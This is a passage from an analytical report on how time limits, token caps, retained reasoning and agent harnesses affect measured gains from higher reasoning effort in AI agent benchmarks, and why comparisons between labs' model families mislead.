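The two-hour trials also had a higher limit on network runs, 1,000 instead of 50. A typical 25-minute trial used about half of its 50 runs or fewer, so the limit did not hold it back. But a typical two-hour trial used far more than 50, so the improvement came from the extra time and the extra runs together. Every trial in this test used xhigh effort, so the test doesn't show whether Neon would still do better at medium effort if it had two hours.

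### How a clock turns thinking into fewer actions

The number of actions that fit into a time limit is roughly:

actions = time limit / (tokens per action / writing speed + time to run the action)

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and each action takes five seconds to run. With 500 tokens of thinking before each action, 150 actions fit into 25 minutes. With 2,000 tokens, only 60 fit. A model that writes 400 tokens per second would drop from 240 actions to 150 with the same change. The slower model loses 60% of its actions and the faster one 38%, even if both make equally good use of each token. Writing speed depends partly on the hardware a company runs its model on, so a difference in gain between models under a time limit may have little to do with reasoning.

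Models do differ this much in speed and habits. In the main test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen both worked for nearly the full 25 minutes, but Astra wrote a median of 37,000 output tokens and Hydrogen 216,000. Some of that gap may come from time spent waiting for code to run. Neon ran its network a median of 21 times at medium effort and 14 times at xhigh, which is consistent with longer thinking leaving less time for tests.

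A time limit does less harm to an agent that stops early. Sonnet 5.5 stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at low and medium effort, and after 15 to 18 minutes at high and xhigh. Most of its gain probably came from working longer, which it could do without reaching the limit. Opus 5.5 also worked longer at xhigh (18 minutes) than at low (11 minutes), but it ran the network fewer times and recovered no more.

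Running out of time is a common way to fail on other benchmarks too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench and tested agents on the new version, 2.1. More than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different models. On a benchmark like this, a higher effort setting could improve an agent's decisions but still lower its score by causing more timeouts.

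### Agents that pace themselves

Some models adjust how long they work to the limit they are given. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) set 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They also ran six models at shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked right up to every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82 to 88% of its time, and Opus 5.5 after 60 to 75%.

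*Bench the Weights* shows nearly the same shares of time used. At top effort, Fable 5.2 used 85% of the 25-minute limit, while Opus used 71% of the 25-minute limit and 65% of the two-hour limit. The two benchmarks have different tasks and harnesses, so the pattern probably comes from the models.

Whether the GPT or Claude models gain more from extra time depends on the starting time limit. Each doubling of the limit added about 5 points for the GPT models, while the Claude models gained about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at limits up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable led by 10 at the full limit.

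A time limit can affect scores even when no run reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the same task. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. No run hit its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs finished within four hours. The other ten took longer, so the instruction may not explain the entire gain. Still, Opus seems to plan less work when told it has less time. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and scored the same on the aircraft task with eight hours as with sixteen.

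### Swapping the harness

Each lab's models usually run in that lab's own harness, which could explain part of any difference between families. Faro and colleagues checked this by running two models in OpenAI's Codex on the nine repair problems. Opus 5.5 recovered 28% in Codex and 27% in Claude Code. Neon recovered 30% in Codex and 25% in Google's Antigravity, a difference that came from a single solved trial.

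Opus also stopped at almost the same time in both harnesses, after a median of 17.6 minutes in Codex and 17.7 in Claude Code. None of its 18 Codex trials reached the limit, whereas Neon reached it in 15 of 18 with the same setup. This is good evidence that the model, not the harness, determines when Opus stops. The evidence on scores is weaker because a test this small could easily miss a real difference of several points.

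Buchanan and colleagues found that scores differed greatly between two harnesses, mostly because one was faster. At Terminal-Bench's normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a plainer harness. When the agents had up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Raising reasoning effort under the normal limits might therefore produce a smaller gain in Terminus-2 than in Codex, although Buchanan and colleagues did not test this.

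### When a cap cuts off the answer

Testers often cap the number of tokens in a response, and reasoning usually counts toward the cap. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, this typically goes wrong when a tester copies a cap from a setup for models that answer directly. The reasoning uses up all the allowed tokens, and the grader records a zero.

A small change in the cap can change the score a lot. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy was 51.6%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% of responses hit the cap and accuracy was 92.0%. Doubling the cap again added about one point. When a model reasons at length, even a much larger cap can be too small. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the cap for a small Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. The model hit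 the new cap in 93.3% of attempts, and its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%.

The effect on a gain is easiest to see by splitting the success rate in two:

success rate = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Suppose that 98% of responses finish at low effort and 60% of those are right, for a success rate of 59%. At high effort, 80% of the finished responses are right but only 70% finish, which gives 56%. Reasoning appears to cost 3 points, when a larger cap might have shown a substantial gain. (It would not necessarily show 20 points, because the unfinished questions are probably harder than the rest.)

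Cutting a model's reasoning short can make it less accurate than if it hadn't reasoned at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested four models on mathematics problems with reduced token budgets. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right with no reasoning, but 17% when its reasoning was cut off at half the budget that suited it. Using the same cap for every model puts families that write more before answering at a disadvantage, because the cap is more likely to cut off their reasoning.

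Very high token caps cut off few responses. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 responses from three models reached a cap of 65,536 tokens. At least 25 of those ended in exact repetition, so a higher cap would probably not have helped them.

A cap can cut off an agent's turn before the model has chosen an action. The harness must then end the run, try again or prompt the model for an action anyway. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), the harness closed any reasoning that reached 4,000 tokens and prompted the model for a command. This happened on 2.0 to 6.9% of reasoning turns in the main runs, and leaving those turns out did not change the paper's conclusions.

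### Reasoning that does not come back

The prompt a model gets at each turn normally includes past actions and tool results, but the harness or the company's server may leave out the reasoning behind those actions. The agent then has to work out again why it took them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how strongly the harness can affect a measured gain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, and its score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many human players take. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the visible notes it chose to keep. The other also kept the hidden reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes earlier parts of the conversation when the conversation gets too long.

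| Effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort setting from low to max increased Astra's score by 45 points in the standard harness but by less than one point in the other, where its score was already close to the ceiling. The standard harness results alone would suggest that Astra depends heavily on its effort setting. Much of the extra reasoning in that harness may have gone into rediscovering what the model had already worked out.

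The left column also shows Astra doing twice as well with no reasoning as at low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. Like Kimi K3, Astra may write more of its working in visible text when reasoning is off, which could help because this harness keeps visible notes but not hidden reasoning.

An earlier test by OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while writing a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI published a score only for both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in the higher score. According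 to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

A harness that drops all earlier reasoning matches the normal conditions for Qwen models but not for GPT models. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning visible. The standard prompt formats for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove it by default, and DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps it only when the model is using tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

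The Chinese company MiniMax had this problem with its M2 model and traced many users' failures to OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which had no way to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it (MiniMax, 2025). BestHub's *Why AI Agents Fail* reports that without this reasoning, M2 fell from 87 to 64 on a tool-use test and from 44.0 to 31.4 on web research, but only from 69.4 to 67.2 on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are second-hand, and the small drop on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, doesn't fit well with MiniMax's own report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which names software engineering among the areas with particularly large improvements from keeping the reasoning.

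Independent experiments had more mixed results. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran agents from the same starting points with their earlier reasoning either kept or dropped. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, dropping the reasoning lowered four models' scores by 9 to 23 points. On simulated science experiments, it made no clear difference to the success of four Qwen3 models, while gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks with its reasoning dropped and only 3 with it kept. The researchers built the prompt history for the gpt-oss runs themselves, which may have contributed to the poor result with reasoning kept.

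Mouseli and Moayedi tested the effect of reasoning at each turn separately from the effect of keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. Their agents moved files while background events locked and unlocked them, so the agents had to keep track of which files were safe to touch. With no reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rules. With fresh reasoning at each turn, the rate was about 2%, whether or not the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. In runs twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. But when a file's lock changed after the model had noted its state, an agent without fresh reasoning often acted on the outdated note.

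Keeping earlier reasoning does not always improve results. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, keeping it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results on three of four conversation tasks. It seems to help most when a task is long, when earlier conclusions stay true, and when the lab trained the model to rely on them.

### What a report needs to state

A single score can hide most of these choices. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness, although Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%. To interpret a gain from reasoning, a reader needs the following for both the lower and higher effort settings.

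| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Time | The limit, what the agent was told about it, the time used and the share of runs that timed out |
| Output | Any cap per response or per run, whether reasoning counts toward it and the share of responses cut off |
| Memory | Whether earlier reasoning returns to the model and what happens when the history gets too long |
| Harness | Its name and version, the tools it provides and any settings that change with effort |
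| Other limits | Maximum steps and spending, and whether the agent could look up answers |

Counts of how runs ended are as important as the limits. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares runs with and without reasoning only when both produce usable answers at similar rates. For agents, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides failures into timeouts, early exits and harness errors. If a higher reasoning setting mainly turns early exits into timeouts, the time limit is the next thing to change.

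Testers can estimate how quickly a gain would shrink under shorter time limits without rerunning any attempts. *AlphaDiana* (2026) re-scored finished attempts under 17 shorter limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived too late. Re-scoring can't show what a longer limit would add. It is also accurate only if the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit, which is unlikely for a model that paces itself, as Opus 5.5 does.

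## Why comparisons between labs mislead, and study designs that help

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study first released in 2025, directly challenges the idea that reasoning helps agents. The team tested models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They write in the abstract that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", but in the results section they make the weaker claim that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

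In the paper's appendix, accuracy fell in just under half of the comparisons (17 of 36), rose in 15 and did not change in 4. Without the ties, the split is 17 to 15, and 32 coin tosses would usually split at least that unevenly. Most of the comparisons also use a single run per setting, because repeats cost too much, and five of the nine benchmarks have 65 tasks or fewer.

| Model | Settings compared | Rose | Tied | Fell | Average change, in points |
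|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No reasoning → 4,096 tokens | 3 | 1 | 6 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reasoning → 4,096 tokens | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No reasoning → 4,096 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| o4-mini | Low → high | 6 | 2 | 4 | +4.1 |

OpenAI's o4-mini improved in half of its comparisons, and the three Claude models improved in 9 of 24. Every Claude comparison started with reasoning off, while every OpenAI comparison started at low effort. OpenAI's models could have made better use of reasoning, or turning reasoning on may do less for an agent than turning it up. A regression couldn't estimate these effects separately, because its columns for the lab and the type of comparison would be identical.

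"High" also meant different things for the two labs. The Claude budget of 4,096 tokens was the default for "high" in LiteLLM, a library that sends requests to many companies' models. Pydantic's library would have set a budget four times as large. OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its levels correspond to, which Kapoor and colleagues list as one of the obstacles they met.

The largest gain in the study has also shrunk. In the paper, o4-mini rose from 30.9% to 58.0% on USACO, a set of olympiad programming problems. Princeton University's live leaderboard, *HAL*, now lists 53.1% and 64.8%, a gain of 12 points instead of 27.

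### How the harness changed the ranking of labs

The 36 comparisons include only one harness for GAIA, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. Kapoor and colleagues also ran some of the models in their own general-purpose harness, but left those runs out of the main analysis because the set was incomplete. The table shows each model at its lower and higher setting, with output tokens in millions.

| Model | Harness | Output tokens | Accuracy |
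|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Open Deep Research | 1.94 → 15.61 | 47.9% → 55.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Open Deep Research | 1.51 → 3.34 | 37.0% → 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Open Deep Research | 1.80 → 1.95 | 28.5% → 25.4% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose | 5.03 → 5.06 | 58.2% → 54.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 0.77 → 1.55 | 56.4% → 64.2% |

In Open Deep Research, o4-mini gained 8 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 1. In the general-purpose harness, Sonnet gained 8 and o4-mini lost 4. Part of the reason may be that moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort multiplied its output tokens by eight in one harness and barely changed them in the other. With 165 questions and single runs, the reversal is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a researcher who tested only one harness could have reported that OpenAI's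 model benefits and Anthropic's doesn't, or the opposite, depending on the harness.

A poor fit between model and harness can also greatly inflate the measured gain from reasoning. In the general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without reasoning and 64.8% with it, a difference far too large to be chance. But it scored 57.6% without reasoning in the Open Deep Research harness, so most of the gain probably came from the low baseline in the general-purpose harness.

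Lab and harness interact most clearly on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. The SeeAct harness works from screenshots of the page, while Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3, medium | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini, low → high | 31.7% → 32.0% | 18.3% → 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
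| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning → high | 36.7% → 36.7% | 40.0% → 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning → high | 28.3% → 30.3% | 38.3% → 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

Kapoor and colleagues write in summary that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, and it is the only OpenAI model in the table that does not reason before answering. The difference may therefore be between OpenAI's reasoning models and all the other models, rather than between the labs.

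The harness changed scores by up to 13 points here, but it barely changed the gains from reasoning, which were all between −0.7 and +2.0 points. The harness can therefore strongly affect the scores of a lab's models without much affecting how much they gain from extra reasoning effort.

### What a lab's name stands for

When a tester runs one model at two effort settings, any reliable change in success is an effect of the setting, because the tester chose it. Comparisons between labs lack this control. Each lab chooses its models' pretraining data, later training, default settings and harness, and all of these can affect the measured gain from reasoning. The release date can affect it too, and also determines whether a benchmark's answers were already public when the model was trained.

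These features also influence one another. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning visible, so a harness that discards that reasoning removes something the models were trained to use. Labs that release new models frequently may have both newer training methods and newer harnesses. Because two labs differ in several linked features, a gap between their gains could come from any of them.

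Whether a feature counts as a confounder depends on the question. A company that will use Claude in Claude Code at the default setting has no reason to remove the harness from the comparison, because it will use the model and harness together. But for someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's training makes reasoning less useful, the harness is a confounder because it could also explain the result.

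Testing several labs doesn't separate the explanations if there are few labs. Suppose a study covers five families and considers six causes:

gain = a + b₁ × data + b₂ × training + b₃ × dose + b₄ × default + b₅ × harness + b₆ × date

If the features don't vary within a family, the study has five average gains with which to find seven unknown numbers. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit perfectly. Even two explanations can be impossible to tell apart, as in this invented example:

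| Family | Gain, in points | Doublings of reasoning | Ran in its lab's own harness | Lab trained it on long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 10 | 2 | Yes | No |
| D | 10 | 2 | No | Yes |
| E | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Perhaps each doubling of reasoning adds 5 points, or perhaps the lab's own harness adds 10 and long training runs add another 10. Both explanations fit all five gains exactly. Even many repeats of the original study would do less to distinguish them than one test of family D in its lab's own harness, with the amount of reasoning unchanged. In that test, the gain would stay at 10 points if the first explanation is right and rise to 20 if the second is.

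### Predicting a difference and causing one

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a drug works better in one group of patients than in another. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) distinguishes two ideas that researchers often confuse. Effect modification means that an intervention's effect varies with a moderator, such as a patient's hospital or a model's lab. Interaction, in the causal sense, means that the effect of one intervention depends on a second intervention.

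Let Y(high) be a model's success if testers set its effort to high, and Y(high, own) its success if they also put it in its lab's own harness. Effort modifies differently by lab if:

average of Y(high) − Y(low) for lab A's models ≠ average of Y(high) − Y(low) for lab B's models

Effort and harness interact causally if, across the same models:

average of Y(high, own) − Y(low, own) ≠ average of Y(high, plain) − Y(low, plain)

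The first comparison takes the labs as it finds them. In the second, testers change both things themselves.

VanderWeele illustrates the difference with a randomized trial of a drug's effect on high blood pressure. If the drug works better for people with a certain gene, and that gene also affects hair color, the drug's effect will differ by hair color. Hair color is then an effect modifier and could help a doctor predict who will benefit. But dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect, so there is no causal interaction between hair color and the drug.

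*A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* (Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow, 2022) lists four kinds of effect modifier from earlier work by VanderWeele and Robins: direct, indirect, by proxy and by a common cause. Hair color is a modifier by proxy, while a lab is an indirect one, because its decisions about training and other features shape its models. But testers can't move a finished model to a different lab, just as nobody can change where a person was born. They can only change particular features, such as the harness.

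Interaction can also exist without effect modification. VanderWeele imagines a weight-loss drug for children that works better with exercise. If the children who exercise most also eat the most sugar, the sugar may cancel the extra benefit and make the drug appear to work equally well for active and inactive children. Similarly, suppose a harness that keeps earlier reasoning adds 10 points to any model's gain, but labs build such harnesses mainly for models that would otherwise gain 10 points less. The labs' gains would look equal even though adding or removing such a harness would change any model's gain by 10 points.

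VanderWeele also shows that the same data can be enough to establish effect modification but not interaction. This happens when the first intervention is free of confounding but an unmeasured factor affects both the second variable and the outcome. Comparisons between labs usually have this problem. Researchers control reasoning effort, so they can measure how much each lab's models gain from it, but they haven't measured everything else that differs between the labs.

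The two questions therefore need different analyses. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* advises researchers who study effect modification not to adjust for confounding between the modifier and the outcome, because that confounding is part of the modification. In 23 of the 107 such studies it covers, the researchers described their approach only with terms like "interaction" or "stratification", so it is unclear which question they were asking. For agents, researchers asking whether GPT models gain more than Claude models should not adjust for the amount of reasoning, but they have to account for it if they are asking whether GPT models gain more from the same amount.

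### Longer reasoning within cases and between them

Comparing across groups can even reverse a relationship that holds within each group. Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMADRS*, had 25 open models rate depression symptoms from transcripts of 541 interviews between clinicians and psychiatric inpatients. A trained rater had scored each of ten symptoms from 0 to 6, and a model's error was the difference between its score and the rater's.

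Sixteen of the models reasoned before answering. For these, the researchers separated the typical length of reasoning for a given patient and symptom from how far each session departed from it. When reasoning was longer than usual for the case, error was lower, by 0.93 points per standard deviation of logged length. But cases with typically longer reasoning had higher error, by 0.23 points per standard deviation.

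Longer reasoning can reduce a model's errors even when its longest answers are the least accurate, because hard cases need more reasoning and still produce more mistakes. Suppose a model's error on an easy case is 0.6 after 1,000 tokens and 0.4 after 2,000, while its error on a hard case is 1.4 after 4,000 tokens and 1.2 after 8,000. Doubling the reasoning lowers the error by 0.2 in both cases, but a chart of all four answers would make it look as if longer reasoning makes the model worse.

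Kebe and colleagues also take their second result as evidence that models with typically longer reasoning do worse. Their equations don't support this, because they use averages for patients and symptoms, not for models. The first result also needs caution, because the researchers didn't set the length of the reasoning. And 0.93 is nearly as large as the reasoning models' average error on a symptom (0.99), so the relationship can't continue in a straight line for long.

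In the ManyIH-Bench coding tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose steeply with reasoning effort. Yet comparing it with the largest Qwen 3.5 model makes reasoning look harmful, because the Qwen model reasoned for much longer and ranked well below it.

### Designs that rule out explanations

No single study can remove every difference between labs. Each of the following designs deals with some of them.

| Design | What it removes | Main cost or limit |
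|---|---|---|
| Run every model in every harness | Differences between harnesses | The number of runs multiplies, and no harness suits all models equally |
| Measure success and tokens at every setting | Differences in how much reasoning a setting adds | It takes two or three times as many runs, and the curves may not overlap |
| Compare successive releases from one lab | Features that the lab keeps the same | Each release changes several things |
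| Train one base model in several ways | Pretraining data, size and architecture | It requires access to the weights, and usually means small models |
| Predict the gain of a family left out of the analysis | Explanations that fit only the families already tested | It needs many families and does not establish a cause |

Running every model in every harness is the simplest design to understand and among the most expensive. Five models at two settings need 10 sets of runs in one harness and 30 in three. A run of Online Mind2Web cost $452 on average, and Kapoor and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they estimated that evaluating it would cost about $20,000.

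The choice of harnesses still matters. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Opus 4.1 had the best score in the paper, 51.1%, using a harness made for that benchmark. Princeton University later reported that the newer Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in that harness, scoring 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. A study that ran several models in only the older harness would have tested them all the same way and still underestimated Claude. In the network-repair tests, by contrast, moving Opus 5.5 from Claude Code to Codex made almost no difference.

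A dose curve can show that a higher reasoning setting didn't make a model write more. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 0.55 million output tokens with reasoning off and only 0.16 million with it on. Its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.1%. Because the agent wrote so much less, the lower score doesn't by itself show that more reasoning did harm. Token counts don't show which actions the agent left out, so testers also need the logs.

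Comparing releases from one lab holds many of the lab's practices constant. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, and both ran in the general-purpose harness with the same reasoning budget. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, Opus 4 scored 44% with and without reasoning, while Opus 4.1 fell from 54% without reasoning to 32% with it. On 50 software tasks, Opus 4 fell from 34% to 30% with reasoning, while Opus 4.1 rose from 42% to 46%. The change with reasoning differed between the models by 22 points on the airline tasks and 8 points on the software tasks, but both differences could be due to chance. A difference too large to attribute to chance would show that something other than the lab matters, but it would not show what, because a release usually brings new data and new training together.

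Testers also need to check which release they are running. On the day DeepSeek released an updated R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old model's name. Anyone who tested low reasoning effort before that day and high effort after it would have mistaken the difference between the two models for an effect of reasoning.

Comparing versions of one base model that were trained differently comes closest to isolating the effect of training, as in the 2025 experiments that gave Llama new reasoning habits. LlaMADRS includes a few similar pairs of models. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek R1's reasoning barely changed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average error per symptom, from 0.81 to 0.82, but raised an 8-billion-parameter model's error from 1.30 to 1.48.

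Kebe and colleagues also varied the prompt for two versions of Qwen 3 Next, one with reasoning and one without. With a bare prompt, the average error was 0.97 with reasoning and 1.15 without. Adding definitions of the symptoms and worked examples removed the advantage, with errors of 0.89 and 0.88. Because the researchers chose both the version and the prompt, this is a causal interaction in VanderWeele's sense. But the two versions were also trained differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. Outsiders can't run either kind of test on GPT or Claude without the lab's help.

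Another design is to fit an explanation to all but one family, use it to predict the omitted family's gain from reasoning, and repeat this for each family. The explanation is useful if its predictions are more accurate than guessing the average gain of the other families.

The Rails test has enough data for a small demonstration. The first prediction below is the average gain of the other five families. The second uses a straight line, fitted to those five, relating gain to the number of times cost doubled between settings. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

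| Family left out | Measured gain | Predicted from the average | Predicted from the rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 18.3 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Muse | 10.0 | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.0 | 5.7 | −0.4 |
| Claude | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Grok | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | −5.0 | 7.7 | −0.1 |
| Average size of error | | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Predicting each family's gain from its rise in cost, with no information about the lab, cuts the average error nearly in half. This is consistent with the idea that the amount of added reasoning explains much of the gap between families. But six families is a small sample, and chance alone shifts each gain by several points. The GPT and Muse models also had the largest rises in cost and started from medium effort, so the apparent effect of cost may be due to the starting point. Testing all the families from the same starting point would help separate the two effects.

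### Three versions of one claim

Reasoning is a capability lever, something people can change to make a model perform better, such as its size or its tools. Claims about levers often leave out most of what a reader needs to check them. For example, "Reasoning does not help agents" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| In these tests, a 4,096-token reasoning budget did not raise Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy in 7 of 10 comparisons. | The scores, settings, benchmarks and harnesses |
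| On tasks like these, that budget raises Opus 4.1's success rate by less than 5 points on average. | Repeated runs on many tasks, an interval that excludes 5 points, token counts that confirm extra reasoning, and limits that did not cut it off |
| Extra reasoning does not usefully raise agents' success rates. | The same evidence for many families, tasks and harnesses, and a prediction interval for an untested family that excludes a useful gain |

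Kapoor and colleagues' tables already support the first claim. It describes what happened and makes no prediction about another run.

The second claim is much harder to establish, because failing to find a gain doesn't show that there isn't one. If reasoning has no effect and the model succeeds half the time, a test would need about 1,600 independent runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain. With one run per setting on each of 50 tasks, the estimated difference has a standard error of 10 points, which is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

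GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain on SWE-Serve shows that the third claim is false as a general statement. Concluding from Sol that reasoning helps agents in general by that much would be just as wrong. It is true that extra reasoning does not always help agents, but this doesn't help a reader decide whether to raise the setting.

A claim about the effect of reasoning is more useful if it specifies the model, the change in setting, the type of task, the harness, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty, because another tester could then try to reproduce the result. An example is "On 53 software tasks in mini-SWE-agent, moving Sol from low to max effort raised its success rate by 35 percentage points, give or take about 10." This range assumes the 159 attempts at each setting are independent, so it may be too narrow.

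### When an average is what people need

A buyer may not care why models differ. Consider a company whose staff use several models and that must pick one policy for all of them. The figure it needs is the average gain weighted by use:

average gain = sum of (share of tasks × gain for that model)

Suppose a company sends 70% of its tasks to a model that gains 2 points from a higher effort setting and 30% to one that gains 20. Raising the setting for both models adds an average of 7.4 points across the company's tasks. If the company can set effort separately for each model, it should look at the separate gains, because 6 of those 7.4 points come from the second model.

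Across Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points, although most showed no improvement. The total cost of the runs rose by about 5%, from $11,250 to $11,864. Giving the two labs equal weight raises the average gain to 1.3 points, while replacing o4-mini's USACO scores in the original average with the leaderboard's newer ones lowers the gain to zero. Given any of these figures, a buyer with that mix of models would have decided not to raise the setting for all of them. The figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026.

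Pooling can also reveal an effect that is hard to see in single models. Among the seven models that started at low effort on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, only Inkling's gain was clearly larger than chance could explain. But the average gain across all seven, 11 points, is nearly three standard errors from zero, so it is better established than almost any of the individual gains.

Forecasters have another reason to use averages because they often don't know which labs will lead next year or how those labs will train their models. They should pair the average with a prediction interval for a new family. On the Rails data, that interval included both a clear loss and a large gain. Forecasters also need to consider whether test conditions will stay the same. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's large gain from higher reasoning effort almost disappeared in a harness that kept its hidden reasoning,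 so a forecast based on the standard harness would fail if developers switched harnesses.
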